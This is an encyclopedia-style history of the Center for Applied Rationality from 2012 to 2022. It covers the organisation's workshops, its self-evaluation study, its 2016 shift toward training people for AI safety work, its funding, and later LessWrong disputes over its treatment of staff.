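# The Center for Applied Rationality, 2012 to 2026: its mission and its standing on LessWrong

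## CFAR's founding and its first mission, 2012 to 2015

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small California nonprofit that teaches techniques for thinking and deciding, mainly at residential workshops of four to five days. According to CFAR, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. They use "rationality" to cover skill at both forming accurate beliefs ("epistemic" rationality) and reaching one's goals ("instrumental" rationality). In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch added that it does not mean being cold and unemotional like Mr. Spock, whom he considers comically irrational.

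CFAR grew out of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started the forum in 2009 and wrote the long series of essays that its users call the Sequences. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, which works on AI risk and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Before CFAR existed, the Institute also served as the community's rationality organisation.

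The split took about a year. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a week-long "minicamp" on rationality took place in May and June 2011, and a longer boot camp followed that summer. In July 2011 the future CFAR was legally established as the "Feynman Foundation". CFAR later explained that some people had filed the papers "just in case", before Salamon had met Galef or Smith. In March 2012 the organisers offered prizes on LessWrong for exercises that would teach cognitive skills. Until May, when they announced the name CFAR, they had used "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". They ran three more minicamps by the end of July.

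Salamon came from the Singularity Institute, where she had worked since 2008. In 2011 she had volunteered to work on people's difficulty in thinking clearly about AI risk. Galef, a blogger and podcaster, was president until 2016, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Critch had a doctorate and had done research in mathematics. Smith, who also goes by Michael, had a doctorate in mathematics education, the most obvious training in teaching among the founders. Yudkowsky was never on the staff but campaigned for the project.

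### What CFAR said it was for

Yudkowsky made the original case for CFAR in *Center for Applied Rationality*, an undated page from its start-up phase on the website of his Harry Potter fan novel. His example is the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it. A doctoral student commits it by reasoning, "I've put in three years, so I have to finish." The three years are gone, and the student should ask only whether finishing is worth the remaining time. Yudkowsky wrote that several friends of CFAR's organisers had made exactly this mistake. They knew about the fallacy and were very interested in cognitive biases, but others had to argue them out of it at some length because they had never practised overcoming it.

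CFAR's first mission was to invent exercises for correcting systematic errors in human judgement. Psychologists had catalogued many of these errors, but books about them rarely supplied such exercises. Yudkowsky admitted that his evidence that such training would work was anecdotal. He cited people who had trained themselves this way and had negotiated higher salaries, left bad relationships or lost weight, and added that randomised tests were under way. In text accompanying a talk by Salamon in IEET's *Rationality Training* (2013), CFAR similarly described itself as turning the results of cognitive science into techniques.

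By December 2013 CFAR's stated aim had become more ambitious, and bias training was now a means to it. The fundraising post *Why CFAR?* gave the long-term goal as creating people "who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be. CFAR wanted a community with three properties: competence at getting things done, epistemic rationality, and "do-gooding", meaning a desire to improve the world and a readiness to start projects that might.

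CFAR's public statements did not make clear how many people it hoped to reach. *CFAR is coming to the UK!* (MacAulay, 2014), a workshop invitation written by an intern, described a mission to spread the art of rationality throughout the world and "raise the sanity waterline", a LessWrong phrase for the general level of good sense in a population. In keeping with that mission, CFAR helped the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter develop a course on rational thinking for Berkeley undergraduates, and it was trying out shorter, cheaper classes. But its main product was an expensive retreat for a couple of dozen people, and it also ran SPARC, a free summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. The retreat and SPARC make more sense as an attempt to find and train a small number of talented people.

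In its December 2015 mission statement, CFAR leaned towards focusing on a small number of people. It now wanted to help people "meaningfully assist with the world's most important problems", and thought that people of the calibre it had in mind arguably did not exist yet. It had also come to see its three properties as products of one underlying skill. For example, if someone is always late and wishes they weren't, CFAR would treat this as a possible error of belief. Some part of the person may mispredict how long things take, or may not agree that lateness does any harm. On this view, problems of willpower are also problems of accuracy, so the same training can address both.

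### The workshop

CFAR called its standard course the mainline workshop. About 25 participants, five instructors and a few volunteers stayed in a large house for four or five days. They took classes, practised in pairs, and talked over meals and late into the evening. By 2015, the first two days covered the techniques, and participants spent the second half combining them and applying them to their own lives.

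One staple was the trigger-action plan, a resolution of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which psychologists call an implementation intention. For example, someone who wants to stop reading their phone in bed might plan, "When I touch the bedroom door handle at night, I will put the phone on the hall shelf." Unlike "I'll use my phone less", this plan specifies when to act. The trigger is concrete and certain to occur, and the action takes two seconds. The person then rehearses the plan by walking up to the door a few times, so that the handle brings the action to mind.

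The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that anticipates what will happen without deliberate reasoning. The technique is to ask it questions. For example, a student who plans to finish an essay by Friday pictures Saturday morning with the essay unfinished and notices whether that would surprise her. If it wouldn't, she doesn't intuitively expect the plan to work, even if she has written it in her diary. She then asks what went wrong in the imagined week, and perhaps immediately pictures herself going out on Thursday, as she always does. She moves the work to Wednesday and imagines the week again, revising the plan until failure would surprise her.

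A workshop cost $3,900 from 2012 to 2020, and CFAR puts the 2012 fee at roughly $5,500 in 2025 money. Yudkowsky wrote on an early page that the workshops were aimed at "entrepreneurs, hackers, and other ambitious+analytic folk" and priced accordingly, with occasional scholarships. Participants who decided afterwards that the workshop had not been worth it could ask for a refund. The fees paid for more than the workshops, but never for the whole organisation. In 2015, a little over half of the money for running costs came from donations.

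CFAR ran seven mainline workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, when it spent much of the year on a summer programme for MIRI. From 2012 to 2020 it held about sixty retreats of various kinds, each lasting at least four days, with a total attendance of about 1,800 to 1,900. This total counts repeat visits, so the number of individuals was smaller. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR's home page gave the number of workshop alumni as 909 in July 2017.

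### Did it work? CFAR's own measurements

Participants liked the workshops. In 2015, a commenter defending CFAR said the median answer to "are you glad you came" was 9 or 10 out of 10. But people can enjoy a course without changing as a result, and CFAR had set out to get better evidence than satisfaction scores.

CFAR first tested its training with a randomised trial at the summer 2012 minicamps, with 15 applicants admitted by lot and 17 controls. A year later there was no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise, but with so few people the trial could have detected only a very large effect. CFAR told LessWrong readers that it had launched the trial "knowing full well that it was unlikely to tell us much", as a way to find hypotheses for later testing. Two brief measures improved, self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can handle problems) and emotional stability, but the survey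 included so many questions that either result could have been due to chance.

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) reports CFAR's larger effort, a before-and-after survey. Everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 received a questionnaire about a week beforehand. Of the 196 people who completed it, 135 also completed a second one about a year later. The survey had no control group because, Keys explained, a randomised design would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year.

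The results are effect sizes, written d: the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. A d of 0.3 would carry a person from the middle of the original group to its 62nd percentile. A selection of the outcomes, in descending order:

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
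| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | yes |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

Of the 24 outcomes, 13 improved significantly, where chance alone would produce about one. So these people were answering differently, but it is hard to say what caused the change.

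Keys considered other explanations for the gains. People who never returned the second survey might have gained less. If they gained nothing, the true effects would be 69% of the reported size. But at the last two workshops, more follow-up raised the response rate to 88%, and the average effect there matched that of the full sample, so the missing responses probably matter little. People in their twenties might also improve simply with time. Conscientiousness does rise at that age, but by about 0.03 a year, far below the 0.24 reported. Respondents with a long gap between surveys also gained no more than those with a short one.

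That last finding counts against steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a one-off rebound, in which people sign up for a self-improvement course when life is going badly and would have recovered anyway. The evidence about a rebound is thin. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point, and the average of the five replies was very slightly toward "high". He also noted that many people book months ahead, which leaves time for a rebound before the first survey.

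Self-report is the more serious weakness. The two largest effects are on questions Keys wrote for the survey about things the workshop teaches people to value, such as planning for obstacles. Graduates may have learned which answers are considered good, and Keys advised giving those two results less weight. He was also surveying participants' friends to help with this problem, but was still collecting the data.

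The study provides almost no evidence about cognitive bias, the subject CFAR had started from. It included tests of four reasoning errors. To avoid practice effects, half the participants took each test before the workshop and half after, which left the groups so small that three of the errors did not show up even in the sample as a whole. On the fourth test, a logic puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference well within chance. The study also did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their effect on the world. It does provide evidence that people who went to a workshop described themselves as somewhat happier and better organised a year later, but it does not establish how much of that the workshop caused.

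### What LessWrong made of it

LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. The fundraising post *Why CFAR?* has 110 karma, the equivalent posts for 2014 and 2015 have 92 and 73, and the announcement of the longitudinal study has 54. These scores are a weak gauge of what the forum thought of CFAR, because people vote on a text rather than on the organisation, and fundraising posts mostly attract readers who already care.

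Donations are stronger evidence of CFAR's standing, since donors gave their own money. The 2013 appeal, in which backers promised to match up to $150,000 in gifts, met its target. One user gave $40,000, and dozens of others reported gifts of 40 euros or more. Several hoped CFAR would do more than run a good course. One reader of CFAR's post called it the "ultimate hedge" for MIRI, reasoning that if MIRI turned out to be working on the wrong problem, CFAR's graduates would be the ones to notice and do whatever was needed instead.

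The doubters in the same thread were mostly sympathetic. A would-be donor praised CFAR for running a randomised trial at all, then asked why it seemed to ignore the disappointing result and whether any evidence would ever persuade it to close. Another commenter thought CFAR's training at the time was valuable less as education than as research and development towards something that might one day pass a proper test. Others criticised the staff's credentials. One wrote that self-help teachers usually have a track record only in making a living as self-help teachers, and that he saw no difference here. The reply was that nobody could have a record in a subject CFAR was still inventing, which was fair but left buyers with little evidence to judge the training by.

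Benjamin Hoffman, who had attended a workshop, used a conditional pledge to push CFAR to do more research. In *CFAR*, he listed what the organisation had agreed to do if enough people gave to activate the pledge, including three more online experiments, an in-person randomised trial of one technique for forming accurate beliefs, and taking part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study. In an undated thread, *Is it correct to compare CFAR with religions and mumbo jumbo?*, a commenter proposed a simpler check, which was to see whether the workshops raised participants' scores on a test of rationality. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, a CFAR adviser, had a grant of nearly $1 million to build such a test along the lines of an IQ test.

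In the winter of 2014–15, CFAR still claimed on its website to be "breaking new ground" with randomised controlled trials, and a LessWrong user advised against donating until it had published one. CFAR conceded that the page was out of date and that it should not be making the claim. It had run one tiny admissions trial and a small online experiment, and it still relied largely on exit surveys and gut impressions to shape its curriculum.

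Complaints about the fee were milder, and were as much about how CFAR charged as about the amount. One commenter argued that if the training produced effective and generous people, CFAR could let them decide afterwards what to pay. A defender pointed to the refund and said that CFAR would go broke if it let people do that, since it had never promised to free anyone of bias in four days. The critic answered that asking for money back is psychologically harder than declining to pay, and worried that an organisation that charges up front can survive as a self-help business even if it fails at its mission.

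By December 2015 that worry had become more pointed. CFAR reported that it had created a measure of participants' "strategic usefulness" and begun tracking it, but then dropped it because it was unwieldy and awkward to use on people. One reader found this alarming, since an organisation whose numbers looked bad would also drop the measure. The reader said that this, together with the summer programme for MIRI and the new talk of "deep caring", looked a little too much like a move from "rationality enhancer" to "cult recruitment vehicle". CFAR's staff apologised for the wording of the passage, which they had already been arguing about among themselves, and rewrote it.

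## The turn to AI safety, 2016 to 2019

In December 2015, a LessWrong reader worried that CFAR was turning into a recruiting operation. A year later, CFAR made its explicit aim AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Salamon (2016) announced the change on the forum on 3 December in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*.

### The announcement

Salamon started from a view close to that of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that general artificial intelligence will matter enormously if anyone ever invents it. CFAR therefore cared a great deal about AI safety, and more broadly about humanity reaching a stable, good future. She argued that efforts toward these goals needed better "collective epistemology", roughly a group's ability to work out together what is true, more than they needed supporters. So she thought CFAR should improve thinking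 among the small number of people working on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about supporters. If a campaign persuaded a thousand more students that AI is dangerous, they could repeat that conclusion, but repeating it wouldn't solve the research problem of making an AI safe. As Salamon put it, nobody yet "has copyable opinions that will get us there". People who can find flaws in plans, including CFAR's own, would be more useful.

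She named three groups to train: students and researchers in AI who wanted to think better, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" curious about how thinking works. She also wrote that the phrase "we believe" described how CFAR would act as an organisation, and that individual staff could believe whatever the evidence led them to.

CFAR's slogan for the approach was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Boosting a signal means spreading an opinion one already holds. A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

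A commenter pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so "boosting" it suggests getting worse. More seriously, the commenter objected that if one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.02, even though the second person was far more wrong. A logarithmic score would separate them widely, which is useful for forecasts of unlikely disasters. Salamon replied that the slogan was "just a pun" and that she meant only that improving people's accuracy was better than promoting any particular view.

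### The debate on LessWrong

A lawyer who had attended a 2011 minicamp made the fullest case against the new focus, in the comments on Salamon's follow-up of 12 December, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (Salamon 2016). The lawyer argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk mattered most, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that conclusion, and would miss what people with other interests could teach them.

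The lawyer added that progress on AI risk is very hard to measure. Anyone can check the global average temperature, but a layperson cannot tell whether AI risk is falling, and if CFAR trained all the experts, few might remain willing to tell it that it was failing. The lawyer did not object to some seminars for AI researchers, but argued that running four a quarter instead of two, and doing less for the general public as a result, would gain little and might increase AI risk by hindering the development of CFAR's methods.

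A supporter answered that seminar counts missed the main benefit, which was coordination. If everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, each can make plans that depend on the others. They can't do this while CFAR presents itself as roughly neutral. This is a reasonable argument for having such a group somewhere, but it doesn't show that the same group should also develop and test general methods of reasoning.

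Another commenter, on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, proposed that CFAR leave AI to a new organisation and keep its own name for general rationality, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell had spun off Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and continued its own work. Otherwise, the commenter warned, people might suspect even CFAR’s general workshops of having a hidden agenda. Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there was too little money and too few capable staff for a good standalone rationality organisation.

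Some people were already suspicious. One commenter said the announcement might be "an admission that this was their endgame all along". Someone else had greatly enjoyed a workshop that May, but had been willing to go partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. They dreaded being taken for one of "the basilisk people", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who didn't help to create it.

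The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual donations. A second donor, who had already stopped, had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes and offered to give more than before to any truly neutral institute that someone founded. Others welcomed the change. One wrote that it was "high time" for CFAR to give up some of its breadth for a more direct effect on "saving the world". Another planned to keep donating, and a third was relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals.

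Some doubted that the new audience needed CFAR. One commenter argued that anyone likely to affect AI safety must know a lot about AI, and that mastering such a subject already takes a fair amount of rationality. The reply was a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped identify the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. While writing a textbook on judgement, his team guessed that they needed about two more years. They then learned that 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. They carried on anyway, and it took them eight years.

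The story shows that expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. Another commenter used it to criticize CFAR, arguing that if Kahneman couldn't apply his own discovery, teachers of rationality might not be able to improve anyone's judgement. A third commenter thought this went too far, since learning about a bias could reduce it without removing it. CFAR had little evidence to settle the question, because its longitudinal study had barely tested for bias.

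Salamon told commenters that the general workshops would continue for now, with about as much development work as before. She thought a varied, independent community improved the art of rationality, and CFAR also needed the fees. In her follow-up, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, she promised to give participants all the information they would want, even where CFAR thought it misleading, and to introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint. She also ruled out any method that would work less well if participants understood it. But CFAR would not promote every use of rationality equally because, she wrote, it was "too small to pursue all opportunities".

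Salamon had trouble putting the new position into words. When people debated the proposition *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, she asked for a "wrong question button". *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) preserves the exchange, in which she also gave CFAR's proper purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She called this "totally different" and admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to say it. She may have meant that people reason well only if they are free to follow an argument anywhere, so even an organisation that wants good reasoning for the sake of AI safety has to let them.

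The formal statement on CFAR's website did not help much. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) complained about jargon, and one was bemused that it contained no concise statement of the mission. Another asked whether there was any evidence that CFAR's trainees were better placed to help the world than equally intelligent people in rich countries.

### How much of a change was it?

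Before the announcement, CFAR had a reputation for cause neutrality, or teaching people to reason without steering them towards a particular problem. In a footnote to her follow-up, Salamon wrote that two of its founders, Galef and Smith, had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation, and that she thought she had "goofed this up" with them. She blamed poor planning rather than scheming, and compared it to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it.

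Salamon later said that she built CFAR for people working on AI risk, and that mass education was never its main aim. By her account, the first 2012 minicamps, which were still legally part of MIRI, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then largely dropped the subject from its official programme, but AI safety remained a substantial motive for her. It led her to try to keep control of the organisation and affected whom she admitted. It was also why she wanted the curriculum to include Bayesian reasoning, a mathematical way of updating beliefs on evidence, which she thought people needed to follow the argument about AI. She said that CFAR's openness about this "varied by year".

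Those recollections date from years afterwards, but earlier evidence supports them. While MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, someone speaking for it on LessWrong was asked whether it had any plan that didn't rely on CFAR. The speaker replied that the backup plans looked a lot like "Try founding CFAR again", because they knew no good way to find more money or researchers without rationalists. CFAR also spent much of 2015 on a summer programme for MIRI, well before it changed its mission.

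So the announcement changed CFAR's stated purpose more than it changed Salamon's own aims. It was a real change for Galef, Smith and the donors who had wanted a neutral organisation. The lawyer had warned that a commitment to AI safety would start to influence what CFAR taught, but by Salamon's account it had been influencing the curriculum and admissions for years.

Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016, according to Timelines Wiki. Salamon succeeded her, and Pete Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director. Galef then ran a project to help decision-makers think more accurately, first called Convergence and later the Update Project. Salamon had described it in December as a small spinoff that would operate under CFAR for the time being and have no opinions on AI.

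### Training people for AI safety

The MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which CFAR ran for almost three weeks in July 2015, was the early model. In explaining a grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy said it had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement over two years. It named the summer programme as a possible exception, because it understood that the programme had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI.

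In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, or AIRCS. They ran seven more that year and many more in 2019. On its website, MIRI described the workshops as a mixture of CFAR-style rationality training and discussion of AI risk, including forecasts, technical problems and possible directions for research. Participants practised asking whether AI was dangerous at all and how they would try to make a superintelligent system safe. They also discussed how to keep thinking sensibly when the stakes seemed overwhelming. Many came more than once, returning to their jobs or studies for some months in between to absorb the ideas.

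AIRCS also served as a hiring process. Staff assessed people's technical ability and looked for recruits for MIRI, in a setting that encouraged intimate conversation. These aims conflict because someone who hopes for a job has a reason to hide their doubts, and a host who hopes to hire them has a reason to prefer some conclusions. Staff later described this tension themselves, and by 2022 Salamon was among the critics of AIRCS.

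By late 2019, these programmes for potential AI safety researchers took up about half of the days CFAR's staff spent on workshops. Mainline workshops, reunions and other general events for alumni had accounted for about 30% over two years. Salamon defended keeping the general events, saying that CFAR would feel unstable without them. She argued that because CFAR was spreading unusual mental techniques, it needed to try them on varied, articulate people who would say when one seemed harmful.

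CFAR described itself publicly in broader terms than that division of time suggests. The opening of its *Mission* page, which contrasts what one person could do in 1018 and in 1918, seems to date from 2018. It mentions AI only as one of several threats, alongside bioengineered weapons and climate change.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy was the largest known funder. These are its grants as Timelines Wiki lists them:

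| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC, the summer programme for teenagers |
| July 2016 | $1,035,000 | General support |
| May 2017 | $340,000 | A European summer programme |
| January 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | Final "exit" grant |

Open Philanthropy's grants add up to about $3.6 million, a third of it for the summer programmes. That fits the EA Forum's page on CFAR, which puts Open Philanthropy's total at over $3.5 million by June 2022. The page also lists two smaller funders: Effective Altruism Funds, which gave more than $300,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave more than $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only $260,000 of that in 2019, so most of its money came later.

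CFAR also asked the public for donations, and its 2017 fundraiser brought in $759,829, slightly above the target. In 2016, a reader who planned to give to MIRI asked whether to give to CFAR instead. Salamon answered that both were "very good buys" but that she expected the case for MIRI to be more straightforward. Donations to MIRI funded AI research directly, so a donor didn't have to believe that CFAR's workshops made people better at that research.

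### The misconduct case

CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because it had mishandled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulative behaviour made that year against one of its alumni. It had left such disputes to a volunteer council of alumni, which it disbanded in September for poor decision-making in the case. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had succeeded Michaud as executive director, apologised to those involved. To the extent that the council had lacked resources and oversight, he wrote, "that is our fault and not the fault of the volunteer council members".

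CFAR said in its January 2019 newsletter, archived with *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, that it had been working to understand what had happened and what mistakes it had made. Telleen-Lawton published a fuller review in March. The missed fundraiser left a shortfall, and in April the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds, gave $150,000 so that CFAR could avoid major cuts for a few months.

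### Impact claims and the questions of December 2019

In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk. They covered MIRI, the discussion platform Arbital and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology. Commenters had already cited the institute to defend CFAR's new mission. They said that the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn had attended CFAR workshops and then, with other alumni, helped to found the institute and organise a conference in Puerto Rico. They believed the conference had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety.

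If CFAR was necessary to that chain of events, it easily repaid its cost. But people who choose to attend such a workshop may already be inclined to start such projects. CFAR's follow-up conversations with alumni had the same problem. According to one commenter, Salamon said that alumni listed things they had done since attending but didn't know whether the workshop had played any part, and that over many conversations the connection came to seem obvious to her.

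CFAR invited questions in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a LessWrong thread that drew 329 comments. One user asked what CFAR was for, three years after it had announced a search for a clear and simple mission. Salamon's "closest current stab" was the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", a name that staff had been joking about for months. By singularity scenarios she meant futures transformed by superintelligent AI. In her opinion, thinking about them is typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. For example, someone might go to the beach with friends to avoid burnout and find the conversation meaningless because it has nothing to do with the fate of the world. CFAR would help such people keep their common sense.

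In the same answer, she credited AIRCS and related programmes with helping to educate new MIRI staff. She first wrote that "N hires" had come out of them, without filling in the number, and conceded that some would have happened anyway. A reader noticed the missing number, and the text now reads "a sizable number of MIRI hires".

Ben Pace, a LessWrong user, criticised CFAR in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. He estimated that at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events hadn't read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays, and felt no need to turn their insights into arguments that others could check. They might learn valuable things about themselves, he wrote, and still have nothing to add to common knowledge in five years. Salamon called this her favourite question so far. She said that ever since the first paid workshops, many participants had come without having read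 the Sequences, partly because CFAR had wanted to reach a wider range of people.

Another staff member answered that CFAR worked more on helping to create scientists than on doing science, so it looked for useful skills that scientists tended to neglect. That was why it had experimented with circling, a group exercise in which people say what they are feeling and guess what others feel. One person might say, "I have a story that you're feeling defensive", and the other would confirm or correct it. CFAR hoped this would make researchers better at sharing hunches they couldn't yet put into words. A sceptic asked why anyone should trust the corrections, or expect the skill to carry over to research. The staff member conceded that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to value circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that felt "epistemically unhealthy".

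In a comment drafted in 2019 and edited in 2023, one insider said that CFAR had no system for tracking its predictions or experiments and didn't really run formal experiments. This account is especially awkward because CFAR had taken its slogan from a forecasting score.

CFAR made one concrete change in response to concerns like Pace's by planning sabbatical months for 2020, partly to give staff who hadn't finished the Sequences time to read the rest. Of the nine staff it counted in the thread, five had read the Sequences and been deeply shaped by them, two had read about a third, and two had read little.

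## The pause in workshops and the reassessment of CFAR's record, 2020 to 2024

CFAR stopped its regular workshops when the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020, because thirty-odd people could not share a house for four days during a lockdown. It is less clear why the workshops didn't return once vaccines were available.

### Why CFAR didn't simply restart

Salamon wrote on LessWrong in October 2021 that MIRI had paid the direct costs of AIRCS, the workshops for computer scientists, and had lent researchers to help, because it needed to hire for particular research programmes. MIRI had since discontinued those programmes, which she called the main reason AIRCS hadn't resumed after vaccines became available.

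Salamon's reasons for not restarting the mainline workshops were more personal. In May 2022 the LessWrong user niplav posted *What is going on with CFAR* (2022). Salamon replied that she was glad people had been able to attend mainlines and would probably help a colleague who organised one, but that she didn't "quite have the stomach for it". She said running them no longer helped with the questions she was trying to understand.

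She had also changed her mind about how people at CFAR should work together. In 2021 she wrote that CFAR now took more care not to let anyone speak for the others, or to organise people into "a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". Most staff worked by the hour, so that nobody felt obliged to fill time with something that looked like CFAR work. By 2022 a "telos committee" (from the Greek for purpose) approved spending. It checked that someone really cared about a project, and tried not to make that person persuade everyone else. CFAR dropped projects that nobody really cared about, including the mainline workshops.

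One commenter doubted that this was a good way to choose projects, arguing that many extremely valuable projects are boring and that the people doing them feel burnt out much of the time.

CFAR ran a series of four mainline workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022, organised by John Steidley and Irena Kotíková, according to *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025). *Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023 and the Epistea* (2023), by the organisers of a larger programme of events in Prague that autumn, also mentions the series. CFAR's mainline workshops therefore had two gaps of about three years each, rather than one of more than five.

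The Czech workshops took place in a village about 90 minutes from Prague and differed somewhat from CFAR's older ones, which had encouraged participants to look for "bugs", meaning problems in their lives that they could fix. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* dropped that approach and proposed to start from what a person wants. It also promised that the workshops would cover the limits of improved productivity. Kingsley called the series successful, though he was writing for CFAR's own website three years later.

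CFAR also made its participant handbook public, so people could study the techniques without going to a workshop at all.

### The October 2021 thread

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, started the longest public argument about how CFAR treated people. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that aimed to save the world, had just described its intensive psychological work on its members. Taylor argued that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

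Much of Taylor's post was about MIRI, especially its secrecy about research. Her main complaint about CFAR was about "debugging", a conversation in which one person helps another find what is going wrong in their thinking or motivation. Taylor wrote that Salamon did a lot of it and that people debugged those they had power over. Taylor had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with disputes over who should stay in the organisation. An employee whose manager says his objection is really a psychological defence can't easily tell whether the manager is helping him or trying to win the argument.

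Taylor also described her own psychotic break in October 2017 and several other psychiatric crises in the surrounding social circle. She acknowledged that not everyone affected had worked for MIRI or CFAR, which made it hard to hold the organisations responsible. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that most and perhaps all of these people were involved with groups hostile to MIRI and CFAR that drew members from the same network. He said he lacked hard evidence for some of this. A former CFAR employee knew of no staff member who had experienced a psychotic episode during or after working there.

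A pseudonymous commenter made more detailed allegations about working at CFAR. The commenter wrote that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by leaders, while leaders could refuse to be debugged. According to the commenter, staff also had to take part in circling, an exercise in which people discuss what they and others are feeling, and felt pressure to defer to Salamon's judgement. The commenter also accused leaders of casting colleagues as characters in stories to blame them.

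Salamon conceded that she could think of at least three people who had debugging "sort of forced" on them, as a visible expectation of their job. She said this was clearly not okay and predictably harmful, as has long been recognised in ethical guidelines for therapists. She believed most staff had not experienced it and that it was more common in the early years.

She also agreed that people had deferred to her too much, and described a habit she thought had encouraged it. She would conceal her own opinion, offer evidence against the other person's view, listen to the revised view, and repeat until the person deferred to her, which "on some level was what I wanted".

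Former staff disputed much of the rest. One who worked there from 2016 to 2020 called several of the allegations "flatly false" and said it had always been easy to refuse debugging by Salamon. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the mainline workshops for about two of those years, thought the claim about stories read as "outright false". But he had boycotted staff circling for several months, until CFAR told him it was part of the job.

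These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because if leaders pressed debugging on three or four people over several years, most of their colleagues could truthfully say it had never happened to them. Salamon offered to supply addresses for an independent, anonymous survey of past and present staff, which would be better evidence than the recollections of those who chose to comment.

Sabien agreed with the pseudonymous commenter that CFAR had stopped developing new techniques. He thought it "really really bad" that it had published no substantially new material in his last year there or, as far as he knew, in the three years since. Someone who worked there from 2014 to 2016 said one reason was that CFAR had used the capacity freed by smoother operations to run more programmes, although staff had expected to use it for research.

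A commenter in the same thread guessed that CFAR had become "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else". Salamon replied, "Actually, that was true for the last few years", apart from an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but said it was no longer true. Sabien added that recruitment had been a much smaller part of CFAR's work from 2015 to 2018. The commenter's figure roughly fits late 2019, when programmes for potential AI safety researchers took up about half of workshop time.

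### Was CFAR defunct?

By May 2022, when niplav posted the question, CFAR hadn't updated its website since December 2020, and people on the forum had begun to call the organization "defunct". The post had 95 karma when Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy in March 2026.

Salamon replied, "CFAR is not defunct." She was writing from a small experimental workshop with two colleagues and seven other people. The core staff had shrunk to four, all part-time. Sabien, who had moved to MIRI, thought "defunct" was a reasonable description, given that CFAR used to run 5 to 15 workshops a year. He wanted CFAR's status to be clear so that nobody would hold back from working on human rationality because they thought CFAR was already doing it.

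Salamon agreed with him about that. She wished the founders had picked a more modest name, such as "A Center for Applied Rationality", and said that CFAR had no secret knowledge that would put outsiders at a disadvantage. Someone who had left CFAR at the start of 2021 advised beginners against working there to build their skills, saying that CFAR was "unusually likely to be bad for you".

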